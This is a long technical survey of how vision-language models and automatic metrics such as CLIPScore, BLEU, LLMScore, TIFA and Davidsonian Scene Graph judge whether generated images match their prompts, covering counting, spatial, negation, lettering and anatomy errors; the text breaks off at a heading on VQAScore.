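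Lin and colleagues tested the correction on Winoground, a 2022 benchmark of 400 examples. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, as in "a red apple and a blue cup" and "a blue apple and a red cup". The text score is the share of examples in which the model picks the right caption for both images. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always picks the more common caption scores 0%. BLIP's text score rose from 27.5% without the correction to 33.7% with α = 1, and to 36.6% with α tuned on half the examples and tested on the other half. BLIP-2 with FlanT5 rose from 25.3% to 31.5%, and to 34.3% with the best α, 0.76. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 36.3% to 44.3%.

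For BLIP-2, the match score from its Q-Former did better still, reaching 42.5 without the correction. The correction can also lower accuracy. In one part of the ARO benchmark, the wrong captions are the right one with its words shuffled. BLIP picked the right caption 99.5% of the time without the correction and 44.5% with α = 1. It also scored 99.1% when given noise instead of an image, so this test can be solved without the image.

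### Counting what is usually there

Generated images are hard to check because people often ask for unusual combinations, such as a blue apple. Generators also tend to make small errors in very familiar things, such as a sixth finger, an extra leg or a nearly correct word. The checker's language prior favours the normal version, which is usually also what the prompt asked for, so a checker that wrongly reports the normal version hides the generator's error.

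Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, measured this effect with familiar subjects. They used image editors and code to add a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and they rejected unclear results by hand. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three quarters of all answers matched the unaltered subject. For animals' legs, accuracy was 2.12%. The overall average falls to 11.4% without the yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gets half right.

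Newer models do better, but the problem remains. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit's ears. Most counts are small, so that difficulty in counting would not explain the errors. Sixteen models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible numbers. They were right on 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people who saw each image for only a few seconds. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models chose the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested on normal images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. High scores on ordinary counting tests like CountBench are therefore weak evidence that a checker will notice an extra leg.

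When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, the models still gave the usual number 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when a part was added. A checker is therefore more likely to pass an image with a missing part than one with an extra part.

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, so the prior in these tests doesn't come from the question's wording. Recognising the subject in the picture seems to be enough to make the model give the usual number. Lin and colleagues' correction would probably miss much of this bias, because a noise image contains no parrot to recognise. The image encoder doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time, so the language model made little use of information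 that the encoder had supplied.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) also found serious weaknesses when it tested models on real medical images of rare anatomy, matched with typical ones. Using real images avoids the odd look of edited pictures, which might confuse a model.

### Left, right and which colour goes where

Errors about left and right have different causes in different kinds of model. CLIP and its relatives reduce the image to one pooled vector. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) shows that this vector records that two objects are side by side but not which one is on the left, although the vectors of the separate image patches contain that information. Such models preferred a correct left/right caption to its reversal only 51–53% of the time. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou calculated the direction from the patches instead, accuracy rose to 81–96%. A plain CLIP score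 is therefore close to useless for checking the "left of" in the apple prompt.

A VLM that passes all the patch vectors to its language model avoids this loss. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, studied small versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. Image encoders give each patch a position code for its row and column. Cui and colleagues mirrored only the column part of this code and left every pixel in place. The three main models then gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored image on 84–93% of left/right questions. Part of this effect is disruption, since shifting the code by half the image also changed most answers. But mirroring the order of the patches inside the language model changed few answers, so the models seem to get left and right mainly from the encoder.

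In most of the remaining errors, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. It might say that the apples are to the left of the cup and also that the cup is to the left of the apples. Asking in both directions exposes this error, because the two answers can't both be true. Cui and colleagues also cite a test of 14 VLMs in which answers about above and below relied largely on how objects are usually arranged, while the capable models based their answers about left and right on the image.

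Larger models also make errors about spatial relations. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions, with more than 300 of each. It scored 93% on "in front of" questions, where guessing the usual arrangement of objects often gives the right answer.

A similar failure is attaching a colour or an action to the wrong object, which Winoground tests by swapping words in its captions. Its strictest measure, the group score, requires the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. Guessing gets 16.7%. In Lin and colleagues' tests, CLIPScore got 8.8 and LLaVA-1.5 with the correction got 27.5. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75 for GPT-4.1, compared with an estimated 85.5 for people. On ColorSwap, a benchmark that swaps colours between objects, GPT-4.1 scored 91.08 and the CLIP-like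 SigLIP scored 30.33. Large VLMs therefore mix up colours much less than they used to, but checks based on a single similarity score still have this problem.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score is too strict. Suppose a model scores image 1 at 0.9 with its own caption and 0.6 with the other, and image 2 at 0.7 with its own and 0.8 with the other. The group score is zero because image 2 gets the wrong caption. But the two correct pairs add up to 1.6 and the two wrong pairs to 1.4, so the model would match the images and captions correctly if it had to use each caption once. GPT-4.1 scores 91.38 when counted this way, more than the human estimate, although guessing now gets 50%. The stricter score is more relevant to checking generated images, because a checker usually has one image and one prompt and can't use a second pair to work out the answer. Winoground is also small, as *The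 Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) points out. With 400 examples, a score near 70 has a sampling error of about 4.5 points either way.

### "No" and "yes"

Captions seldom mention what is missing from a picture, so a model that learned from them may match "a table without apples" to a picture of apples because the word "apples" fits. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that an earlier study found leading models close to chance on tests with negation, with a strong tendency to treat negated statements as positive ones. Training for negation has helped only somewhat. In a NegBench search task where captions also mention what the image lacks, the best model with the method from *HANCLIP* (2026) ranked the right image first for 46.3% of captions, up from 43.75%.

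Good results on negation can also be misleading. On the negation part of the CREPE benchmark, BLIP-2's match score picked the right one of six captions 14.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. Lin and colleagues got 90.0% by using FlanT5 and scoring each caption by its probability given the image. But the original BLIP scored 60.8% with noise in place of the images, so many of the answers can be guessed from the wording alone.

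A checker can easily avoid negation by asking "Are there any apples?" and accepting the image if the answer is "no". This exposes it to another bias, since many VLMs answer "yes" too often. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, which pairs questions and images so that a model can't succeed by always giving the same answer. MME, an older benchmark, has a similar safeguard in its stricter score, which requires correct answers to both questions about an image. Vo and colleagues found the bias in stronger models too. They showed the models altered subjects, such as animals with an extra leg and logos with an extra stripe, and asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The correct answer was always "no", but the five models gave it only 25.11% of the time.

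The cause of the bias toward answering "yes" is uncertain. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly blamed unbalanced training data without testing the idea. It points instead to how the language model divides its attention between the image, the question and the fixed system text. Further training can reduce the bias but may overcorrect. The *VaPR* models, which learned from pairs of better and worse answers, answered "no" more often than "yes".

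The bias toward answering "yes" causes false passes when the prompt asks for an object, such as apples, and false blocks when the prompt excludes it, as in "a table without apples".

### Misread lettering

When a generator writes "BAKREY" on a shop sign, a VLM may read it as "BAKERY" and accept the image. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) gives the example of "prbolem", which VLMs often return as "problem". Across the 15 systems it tested, altering the text raised the share of wrong words by up to 6.9 percentage points for general-purpose VLMs and by less than 0.8 for traditional text-recognition programs, which work character by character and have no language model to correct the spelling. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same in Ancient Greek and Arabic books. When they changed individual characters, the output of all five VLMs differed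 more from the printed text than that of either of two traditional programs.

These increases are averages over whole texts. On a sign with one word, a single silent correction makes the verdict wrong. Asking the VLM to look for mistakes is not a reliable solution. In *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, Liang and Zhang (2025) found that VLMs were well behind people at detecting and correcting misspellings in real photographs. A traditional program is a sensible second check for plain lettering. It may be less accurate on the decorative or distorted letters common in generated pictures, so a disagreement between the two is a reason for a person to check the image.

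### Malformed hands and bodies

Without special preparation, general-purpose VLMs still missed most malformed people in generated images in early 2026. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) combined five collections of generated images with labels for faults such as missing arms and distorted hands. They listed the faults in a prompt and asked each model whether any were present. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 43.5% of the faulty images, GPT-4o 13.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.9%. When Gemini and GPT-4o reported a fault, they were right about 80% of the time. Training a generator on these verdicts would do little to correct distorted hands.

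In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models and also checked whether the models reported the right defect. They collected 475 generated images with one obvious defect each, 356 similar real photographs, and 119 generated images as they were before an edit added the defect. Each model answers four multiple-choice questions, given separately: whether there is a defect, which part of the scene has it, which box on the image contains it, and what is wrong.

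| Checker | Defective images detected | Real photographs passed | All four answers right on defective images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught nearly every defect but also reported defects in half of the ordinary photographs. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 images were defective, it would flag 99 of them and about 447 good ones, so only 18% of its flags would be correct. The figure for the cheaper Flash Lite would be 58%.

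Good generated images may cause more false alarms than photographs do. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose "none" on all three questions about the place and nature of a defect for 96.3% of the real photographs, but for only 0.8% of the generated images without the defect. In another test, Zhang and colleagues left out the image and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 always chose that option, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose another answer 68% of the time, so a confident description of a defect does not prove that the image influenced it.

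Humans got a perfect score partly because Zhang and colleagues kept only defects that were obvious and easy to describe. Less obvious faults are harder for people too. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for malformed hands in 600 images. By majority vote, the raters caught only 61.8% of the images that the original datasets had labelled as faulty. Pairs of raters showed moderate to good agreement, with an average kappa of 0.64.

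### Resolution, cropping, tools and longer reasoning

The table shows how several remedies changed the accuracy of counts on altered images.

| Remedy | Tested by | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the image's longer side from 384 to 1,152 pixels | Vo and colleagues | very little |
| Removing the background | Vo and colleagues | from 17.1% to 38.1% |
| Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with code | Vo and colleagues | from 23.2% to 25.1% |
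| Blurring everything except the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | up 4.3 points |
| Warning that some images have been altered | Alzahrani and colleagues | from 49.5% to 53.8% |
| Turning on reasoning, in four models | Alzahrani and colleagues | up 3.8 points |

Resolution made little difference because the extra legs and stripes were already large enough to count, but it should matter more for small lettering. Removing the background worked best, probably because it also removes cues to the familiar subject, but an operator can't always do this without deleting something the prompt asked for. Tools gave o4-mini only a small gain, partly because it used them on just 30% of the questions. A checking system could avoid this by cropping every image automatically.

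In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. When o4-mini had tools, however, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked. Evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found signs that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL were more biased than smaller ones, while Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3.

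For malformed bodies, better instructions and examples made a far larger difference. Burgess and colleagues split the task into separate checks for each type of fault, such as "deformed hand" or "missing leg". An object detector finds the people, and the VLM examines each crop together with the whole picture. The image fails if any check finds a fault. On the newest of the five collections, this alone raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.17 to 0.27 for GPT-4o. Adding ten labelled images similar to the one under test to each prompt then raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.82.

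In Vo and colleagues' experiment, example pictures of five-legged pumas did not make the counts any more accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had reported faults too rarely, and examples can change that more easily than they can change a count. Burgess and colleagues also found that automatically written prompts tended to encourage caution, and that telling the model to report a fault even when unsure worked better. Across all five collections, the full system raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall from 43.5% to 90.6%, while its precision fell from 81.7% to 75.5%. With only 400 labelled images, it still reached an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the full version, so an operator could feasibly prepare a new set of examples when a generator starts making different mistakes.

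## Comparing the image or its caption with the prompt

A VLM can describe a picture wrongly or leave out the detail that matters. CLIPScore, the simplest automatic check of a generated image, avoids this problem because it produces no description.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score to grade captions of photographs. Researchers later turned it round to grade generated images against their prompts, and the calculation is the same. If v is CLIP's vector for the image and c is its vector for the text, then

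CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here cos(c, v) is the cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues observed values from roughly 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 rescales these to roughly 0 to 1. One consumer graphics card can score about 4,000 pairs a minute.

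CLIPScore worked well for its original purpose, scoring captions of photographs. Its Kendall correlation with expert ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr, which also needed several captions written by people. When Hessel and colleagues replaced one noun in a true caption, such as "motorcycle" with "bicycle", CLIPScore was higher for the true version 87.2% of the time.

CLIPScore is much less reliable when two texts contain the same words in a different order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a picture of a horse eating grass has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "the horse is eating the grass" and 0.29 with "the grass is eating the horse". CLIPScore multiplies these by 2.5 to get 0.75 and 0.725, which are too close for an operator to tell which sentence is true. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used this pair of sentences to introduce their ARO benchmark in *When and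 why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. Given two such captions, CLIP picked the right one 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, compared with 50% for guessing. It got 62% when the wrong caption swapped the attributes of two objects, for example by calling a cat open and a door crouched.

The likely cause is CLIP's contrastive training, because a batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order. To test this, Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of captions in two standard collections. Most models still matched images and captions almost as well as before, so a model can do well at this task without learning word order. Adding reordered captions to the training batches improved the results on ARO. However, *LLMScore* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting model, NegCLIP, agreed with people about generated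 images only slightly more than CLIP did.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) traces CLIP's bag-of-words behavior to comparisons between an image and a text. That is a reason to caption the image and compare the caption with the prompt, although the result depends heavily on how the two texts are compared.

### From shared words to similar meanings

In the caption route, a VLM receives the image and a neutral instruction, such as "Describe this image", but not the prompt, and writes a caption. Another program, which has no access to the image, then compares the caption with the prompt. If an image fails, a person can read the caption to find out why.

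The oldest comparison methods count shared words. BLEU calculates the fraction of the caption's words that also occur in the prompt, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four fractions, reduced if the caption is shorter than the prompt. The table applies BLEU-4 to three captions for the prompt "three red apples to the left of a blue cup", assuming the image is correct.

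| Caption | Single words | Runs of two | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "three red apples to the right of a blue cup" (false) | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 0.66 |
| "a blue cup with three red apples on its left" (true) | 7/10 | 4/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0 |
| "apples and a cup" (true but incomplete) | 3/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0 |

The false caption scores highest by far because it differs from the prompt by only one word, while the true paraphrase scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the prompt. CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive phrases, but it also penalises paraphrases.

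Both methods also work best with several reference captions for each image, but a generated image has only one, its prompt. In Hessel and colleagues' test with replaced nouns, BLEU-4 scored the true caption higher than the altered one 82.6% of the time with four references and 66.5% with one. For CIDEr, the rate fell from 90.6% to 82.5%.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words, so "scarlet" can match "red". A language model converts each word into a vector that depends on the words around it. For each word in the caption, the method finds the most similar word in the prompt, and the average similarity is the precision. Recall is the same calculation starting from the words in the prompt, and the final score usually combines the two as F1. With one reference, BERTScore gave the true caption the higher score 88.6% of the time. But "left" and "right" tend to have similar vectors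 because they appear in similar contexts, so reversing a relation may lower the score very little.

### A language model that reads both texts

A language model can compare the caption with the prompt point by point. Lu and colleagues' method, LLMScore, starts with a one-sentence caption from BLIP-2. A second model, GRiT, describes separate regions of the image and gives their positions. GPT-4 merges all this into one description organised by object, and then compares the description with the prompt. In one version, it counts the objects and attributes that the prompt specifies and how many of each the description matches:

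score = ½ × (objects matched / objects specified) + ½ × (attributes matched / attributes specified)

The apple prompt has two objects and four attributes, if count and position are included. A description of two red apples to the left of a blue cup matches both objects and three of the attributes, so it scores 0.5 for objects plus 0.375 for attributes, or 0.875. GPT-4 also writes a short explanation of its rating.

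Lu and colleagues collected human ratings of 2,400 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E 2. Some of the prompts tested whether the image generator gave each attribute to the right object. On Stable Diffusion's images for these prompts, LLMScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, compared with 0.18 for BLIP-2's match score and 0.02 for CLIP. LLMScore's correlation was only 0.22 on DrawBench, a more varied set of prompts.

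Most of LLMScore's benefit seems to come from the final comparison between description and prompt. Lu and colleagues tried keeping GPT-4's descriptions but comparing them with the prompts using CLIP or the word-matching method METEOR. The average correlation on general prompts was 0.11 with CLIP and 0.03 with METEOR, compared with 0.28 for LLMScore.

Newer embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector, have narrowed this gap. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested the caption route on prompts averaging more than 250 words, far longer than the 77 tokens that CLIP's text encoder accepts. Thirteen generators produced 2,600 images, and people chose the more faithful image in 12,832 pairs. The table shows how often each method made the same choice.

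| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2 score | 53.6% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro describes, Qwen3-8B compares | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro describes, an embedding model compares | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro compares | 66.5% |

VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. With these long prompts, it worked better to describe the image first and then compare the description with the prompt. A weak language model did this comparison worse than an embedding model, so embeddings are probably the better choice for an operator who can't afford a strong language model.

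Wang and colleagues also asked the VLMs to score the images directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 56.5% of pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on only 4.1%. The researchers attribute these results to the instability of direct scoring, but 4.1% is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A more plausible explanation is that Qwen often gave both images the same score and that ties counted as errors. If so, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of describing the images first.

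Even the best combination chose the wrong image in about a third of pairs. Scores averaged over many images were much more reliable. The embedding version's ranking of the 13 generators had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with −0.16 for CLIPScore.

### Round trips between text and image

The caption route is also a round trip, from the prompt to an image and back to text. If the generator and the captioner both work well, the text at the end should resemble the prompt. Researchers call this cycle consistency. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used round trips in both directions to train a scoring model, CycleReward. For a text y and an image x, the two scores are

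text to image to text: similarity of y and the caption of x

image to text to image: similarity of x and a new image generated from y

For the first, they generated 12 images per prompt with four generators, captioned them with LLaVA-1.5 and compared the texts with SBERT, an embedding model. The image whose caption was closer to the prompt became the preferred one of a pair. The second direction worked the same way for rival captions of a photograph. This gave 866,000 pairs without any human labels. They then trained a model based on BLIP to give the preferred item r(preferred) a higher score than the rejected one, by minimising

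loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The trained model scores an image and a text directly, so it doesn't have to write a caption or generate a picture each time.

On GenAI-Bench, which has human ratings of generated images, the raw round-trip score ordered pairs correctly 52.5% of the time. Training raised this to 55.5% in CycleReward, perhaps because errors in individual captions partly cancelled out. CLIPScore got 49.7%, and the larger version of VQAScore did best of the four, at 64.1%. Replacing LLaVA-1.5 with a newer captioner didn't help, and changing the measure of text similarity made little difference, with results between 54.9% and 55.5%.

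CycleReward did better at grading detailed captions of existing images, scoring 60.5% against VQAScore's 50.2%, although the reference ratings came from other VLMs. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) also grades captions by generating new images from them, and *CycleCap* (2026) uses the same process to train captioners. Comparing images this way is less suited to checking a generator, because it compares one generator's picture with another's. If both draw two apples instead of three, the pictures may match closely despite the error.

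### When the caption leaves something out

The caption "apples and a cup" confirms two of the six atoms in the apple prompt. It omits the number of apples, their colour, the cup's colour and the position. The caption is true of both the correct picture and the picture with two apples, so no method that compares only this caption with the prompt can judge both correctly.

Similarity scores can even be higher for a caption that contradicts the prompt than for one that omits details. "Two green apples to the right of a white cup" is wrong about all four missing atoms, yet six of its ten words occur in the prompt, so its BLEU score on single words is 0.60. "Apples and a cup" has a higher share of matching words, 0.75, but the penalty for being shorter than the prompt, exp(1 − 10/4) = 0.22, reduces its score to 0.17.

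A language model can treat omissions and contradictions differently if its instructions explain how. *Symbal* (2026), which looks for systematic errors in captions, uses an instruction that allows a statement to omit details from a reference text but not to contradict it. If an operator used this rule with the prompt as the reference, the caption "apples and a cup" would pass. The rule would therefore allow false passes, such as the two-apple picture. LLMScore's counting rule penalizes omissions, which leads to false blocks. The same caption matches none of the four attributes, so it scores 0.5 even if the picture is perfect.

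A captioner may omit details it could report if asked. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 11,000 images and videos for features such as number, colour and spatial relation. They classed each caption as correct, wrong or silent about the labelled feature, and asked the same models direct questions. Their "know but cannot tell" measure captures cases where a model answers correctly but doesn't convey the same information in its caption. They report a significant gap between how well the models answer questions and how well they write captions.

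Asking for longer captions helps, but no caption can include every detail. *CapArena* (2025) therefore instructs its human raters to judge which details are important. A captioner that hasn't received the prompt can't choose details based on what the user asked for. Longer captions also give it more opportunities to hallucinate.

### FineGRAIN's division of labour

Withholding the prompt prevents the VLM from simply agreeing with it. VQAScore puts the whole prompt into a yes/no question, which exposes it to the bias toward answering "yes". Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) observed in *FineGRAIN* that, for some kinds of fault, VLMs became less accurate and more likely to confirm a match when they also received the prompt. Withholding the prompt doesn't remove every bias, though, because a VLM may still report the usual number of legs for an animal it recognises.

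FineGRAIN combines this separation with more specific questions. Hayes and colleagues listed 27 failure modes, based on users' complaints, and wrote 25–30 prompts for each. The table groups the failure modes by subject and gives the percentage of images from the generator Flux that people judged correct.

| Subject | Failure modes, with Flux's success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Objects and attributes | counts (0), colour (93), shape (60), texture (43), relative size (43) |
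| Arrangement | spatial relations (50), relations between foreground and background (86), mismatched foreground and background (76), perspective (33) |
| People and movement | anatomy (53), anatomy in motion (79), human actions (72), sequences of movement (52), emotions (77), social relations (85) |
| Lettering | short text (64), long text (0), letters in designs such as logos (79), text combined with tense and style (28) |
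| Events | physics (43), cause and effect (45), past and present actions (58) |
| Unusual requests | negation (25), reversed relations such as a unicorn riding a man (7), surreal scenes (28), abstract concepts (92), blended styles (5) |

In each check, a language model, Llama 3 70B, first uses the prompt and its failure mode to fill in a question template. For "exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas", the question is how many apples and how many bananas there are. A VLM, Molmo-72B, then answers from the image, usually without the prompt. Finally, the language model compares the answer with the prompt and returns a verdict, a score for ranking images and an explanation.

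FineGRAIN only partly hides the prompt from the VLM. Some of its templates call for an open description, such as where the objects are relative to one another. Others give away the expected answer, as in a question about whether a hat is upside down. The questions about physics and about cause and effect refer to the prompt directly.

Hayes and colleagues tested five open generators from 2023 and 2024. On average across the failure modes, people accepted 51% of the images from Flux, 40% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 31% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 24% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 21% from Stable Diffusion XL. The paper's abstract lists SD3-Large instead of Stable Diffusion XL. Current generators are probably better than these rates suggest.

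FineGRAIN matched the human labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore with a pass mark of 0.9. VQAScore did best on colours, at 84%, but matched the labels less than 30% of the time on short and long text. FineGRAIN came close to human performance on counts and long text, but differed from the human label on more than half of the surreal images.

The 67.4% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people rejected about two thirds of all the images, and a checker that rejected everything would agree with them about 67% of the time. Hayes and colleagues first narrowed the test to prompts on which at least one generator succeeded and at least one failed, which should make constant rejection less successful. But no generator produced a correct image for counts or long text, so it's unclear why the results still include those categories. High agreement in those categories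 also shows little, because a checker could get it by rejecting every image. In a separate test of the VLMs, agreement was 76.5% for Molmo, 75.5% for InternVL3 and 74.2% for Pixtral, so the choice among these three made little difference.

### When to caption and when to ask

A caption is enough to find gross failures, such as a missing main subject, and to rank generators on long prompts, where errors on single images average out. It can also reveal things that questions based only on the prompt wouldn't cover. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the picture for "a red book and a yellow vase" also contains a yellow flower.

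A specific question is needed when the verdict on a single image depends on a number, a colour, a position, exact lettering or the absence of something. If the prompt is "a table without apples", a caption that doesn't mention apples is only weak evidence that the image contains none.

The two methods also work well together. A language model can sort the atoms of a prompt into those that the caption confirms, contradicts or doesn't mention. The VLM then answers a question about each atom that the caption hasn't confirmed, including the contradicted ones, since the caption may contain a hallucination. For "apples and a cup", that means four questions. The questions should be neutral, such as "How many apples are there?" instead of "Are there three apples?", so that the VLM still has no information about which answer would make the image pass.

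## Asking questions about the image

A question can test a single atom, but someone has to write it, decide which answer is right and combine the answers into a score. Language models can write the questions for thousands of prompts. The main methods differ in how many questions they use, and in whether their scores are based on the number of right answers or on the probabilities the VLM assigns to those answers.

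The share of questions answered correctly is easier to interpret than a similarity score. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic picture but high for pixel art. The share of correct answers means the same thing for both, and the individual answers show which detail is wrong.

### TIFA: questions with expected answers

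*TIFA* bases its questions on the prompt alone. GPT-3, a language model, follows 15 worked examples to list the prompt's elements and sort them into 12 categories, such as colour and counting. It then generates two questions per element, each with a set of choices and the expected answer. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "how many dogs are in the photo?" (1, 2, 3 or 4).

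A second language model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt twice, once with the answer choices and once without. TIFA keeps a question only if UnifiedQA picks the expected choice and its free-form answer shares enough words with the expected answer. People who read 1,000 of the remaining questions found seven unreasonable.

A VQA model then answers the questions from the image, choosing the most probable option each time. The score is the share of answers that match:

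TIFA = (1/N) × Σ [answer i = expected answer i]

N is the number of questions, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In one example, the prompt describes a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean. The VQA model gives the expected answer to seven of ten questions, so the image scores 0.7. Two of the three mismatches concern the same fault, because one question asks whether the dog is wet and another asks whether it is wet or dry.

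To let researchers compare generators on identical questions, the TIFA team published 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions.

### BLIP-2 as the answering model

*TIFA* tested BLIP-2 and four other models from the same period as the answering model. It measured their accuracy against people's answers to 1,029 of the questions, which covered 126 images. Separately, people rated how well 800 images from five generators matched their prompts. The table shows each model's accuracy, the Spearman correlation between the TIFA score and these ratings, and the time per question on one graphics card.

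| Answering model | Accuracy | Correlation with ratings | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 76.1% | 0.493 | 0.08 |
| OFA | 77.1% | 0.496 | about 0.25 |
| GIT | 79.1% | 0.545 | about 0.25 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.0% | 0.559 | 0.73 |
| mPLUG | 84.5% | 0.597 | about 0.25 |

BLIP-2 was the second most accurate model but also the slowest, so mPLUG became the default. The same version of BLIP-2 also captioned the images, and four text measures were used to compare the captions with the prompts. The best of these measures reached a correlation of only 0.340, close to CLIPScore's 0.332. Asking questions therefore worked much better than captioning with the same model, at least with the older ways of comparing texts.

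More than three quarters of the unexpected answers from the VQA model mPLUG were due to real faults in the generated images. A better generator would make fewer of these faults, so mPLUG's own mistakes would account for a larger share of the unexpected answers.

### Davidsonian Scene Graph: questions that depend on each other

Cho and colleagues' method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), was inspired by the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on meaning. It requires each question to test a single detail of the prompt, without repeating another question, and the full set to cover the whole prompt and nothing else. The checker should also skip any question that no longer makes sense given an earlier answer.

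A language model first splits the prompt into atoms, then turns each atom into a yes/no question, and finally lists which questions depend on others. Separate steps worked better than doing everything at once, because each step had room for more than 20 worked examples instead of fewer than ten. For the prompt "three red apples to the left of a blue cup", the result would look like this:

| Number | Question | Depends on |
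|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there apples? | |
| 2 | Is there a cup? | |
| 3 | Are there three apples? | 1 |
| 4 | Are the apples red? | 1 |
| 5 | Is the cup blue? | 2 |
| 6 | Are the apples to the left of the cup? | 1 and 2 |

If the answer to question 2 is "no", questions 5 and 6 are void. Without this rule, a VQA model may answer that there is no cup and also that the cup is blue.

Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts. They judged that 96.5% of DSG's questions were about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were free of repetition, compared with 65.4%. DSG's questions covered every fact that people had found in the prompts, but some could not be answered from a picture. For example, a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure" led to a question about whether the enclosure belonged to the giraffes.

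The checker's treatment of void questions affects the score. Suppose a picture shows three red apples and no cup. It scores 3/6, or 0.50, if void questions count as failures, and 3/4, or 0.75, if the checker drops them. Dropping them therefore ranks this picture above one with a white cup on the wrong side, which scores 4/6. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this by scoring a void question as "no" without asking it.

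*SVGFaith* (2026), which covers images made of geometric shapes, also keeps every question in the total but applies the dependency gradually. For each question that a given question depends on, it uses the factor

(1 − α) + α × q

where q is the score of the earlier question and α sets how strictly the rule applies. Suppose "Is there a cup?" scores 0.3 and "Is the cup blue?" scores 0.9. With α = 1, the colour question is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. With α = 0.5, it is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.59.

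### VQAScore: one question for the whole prompt
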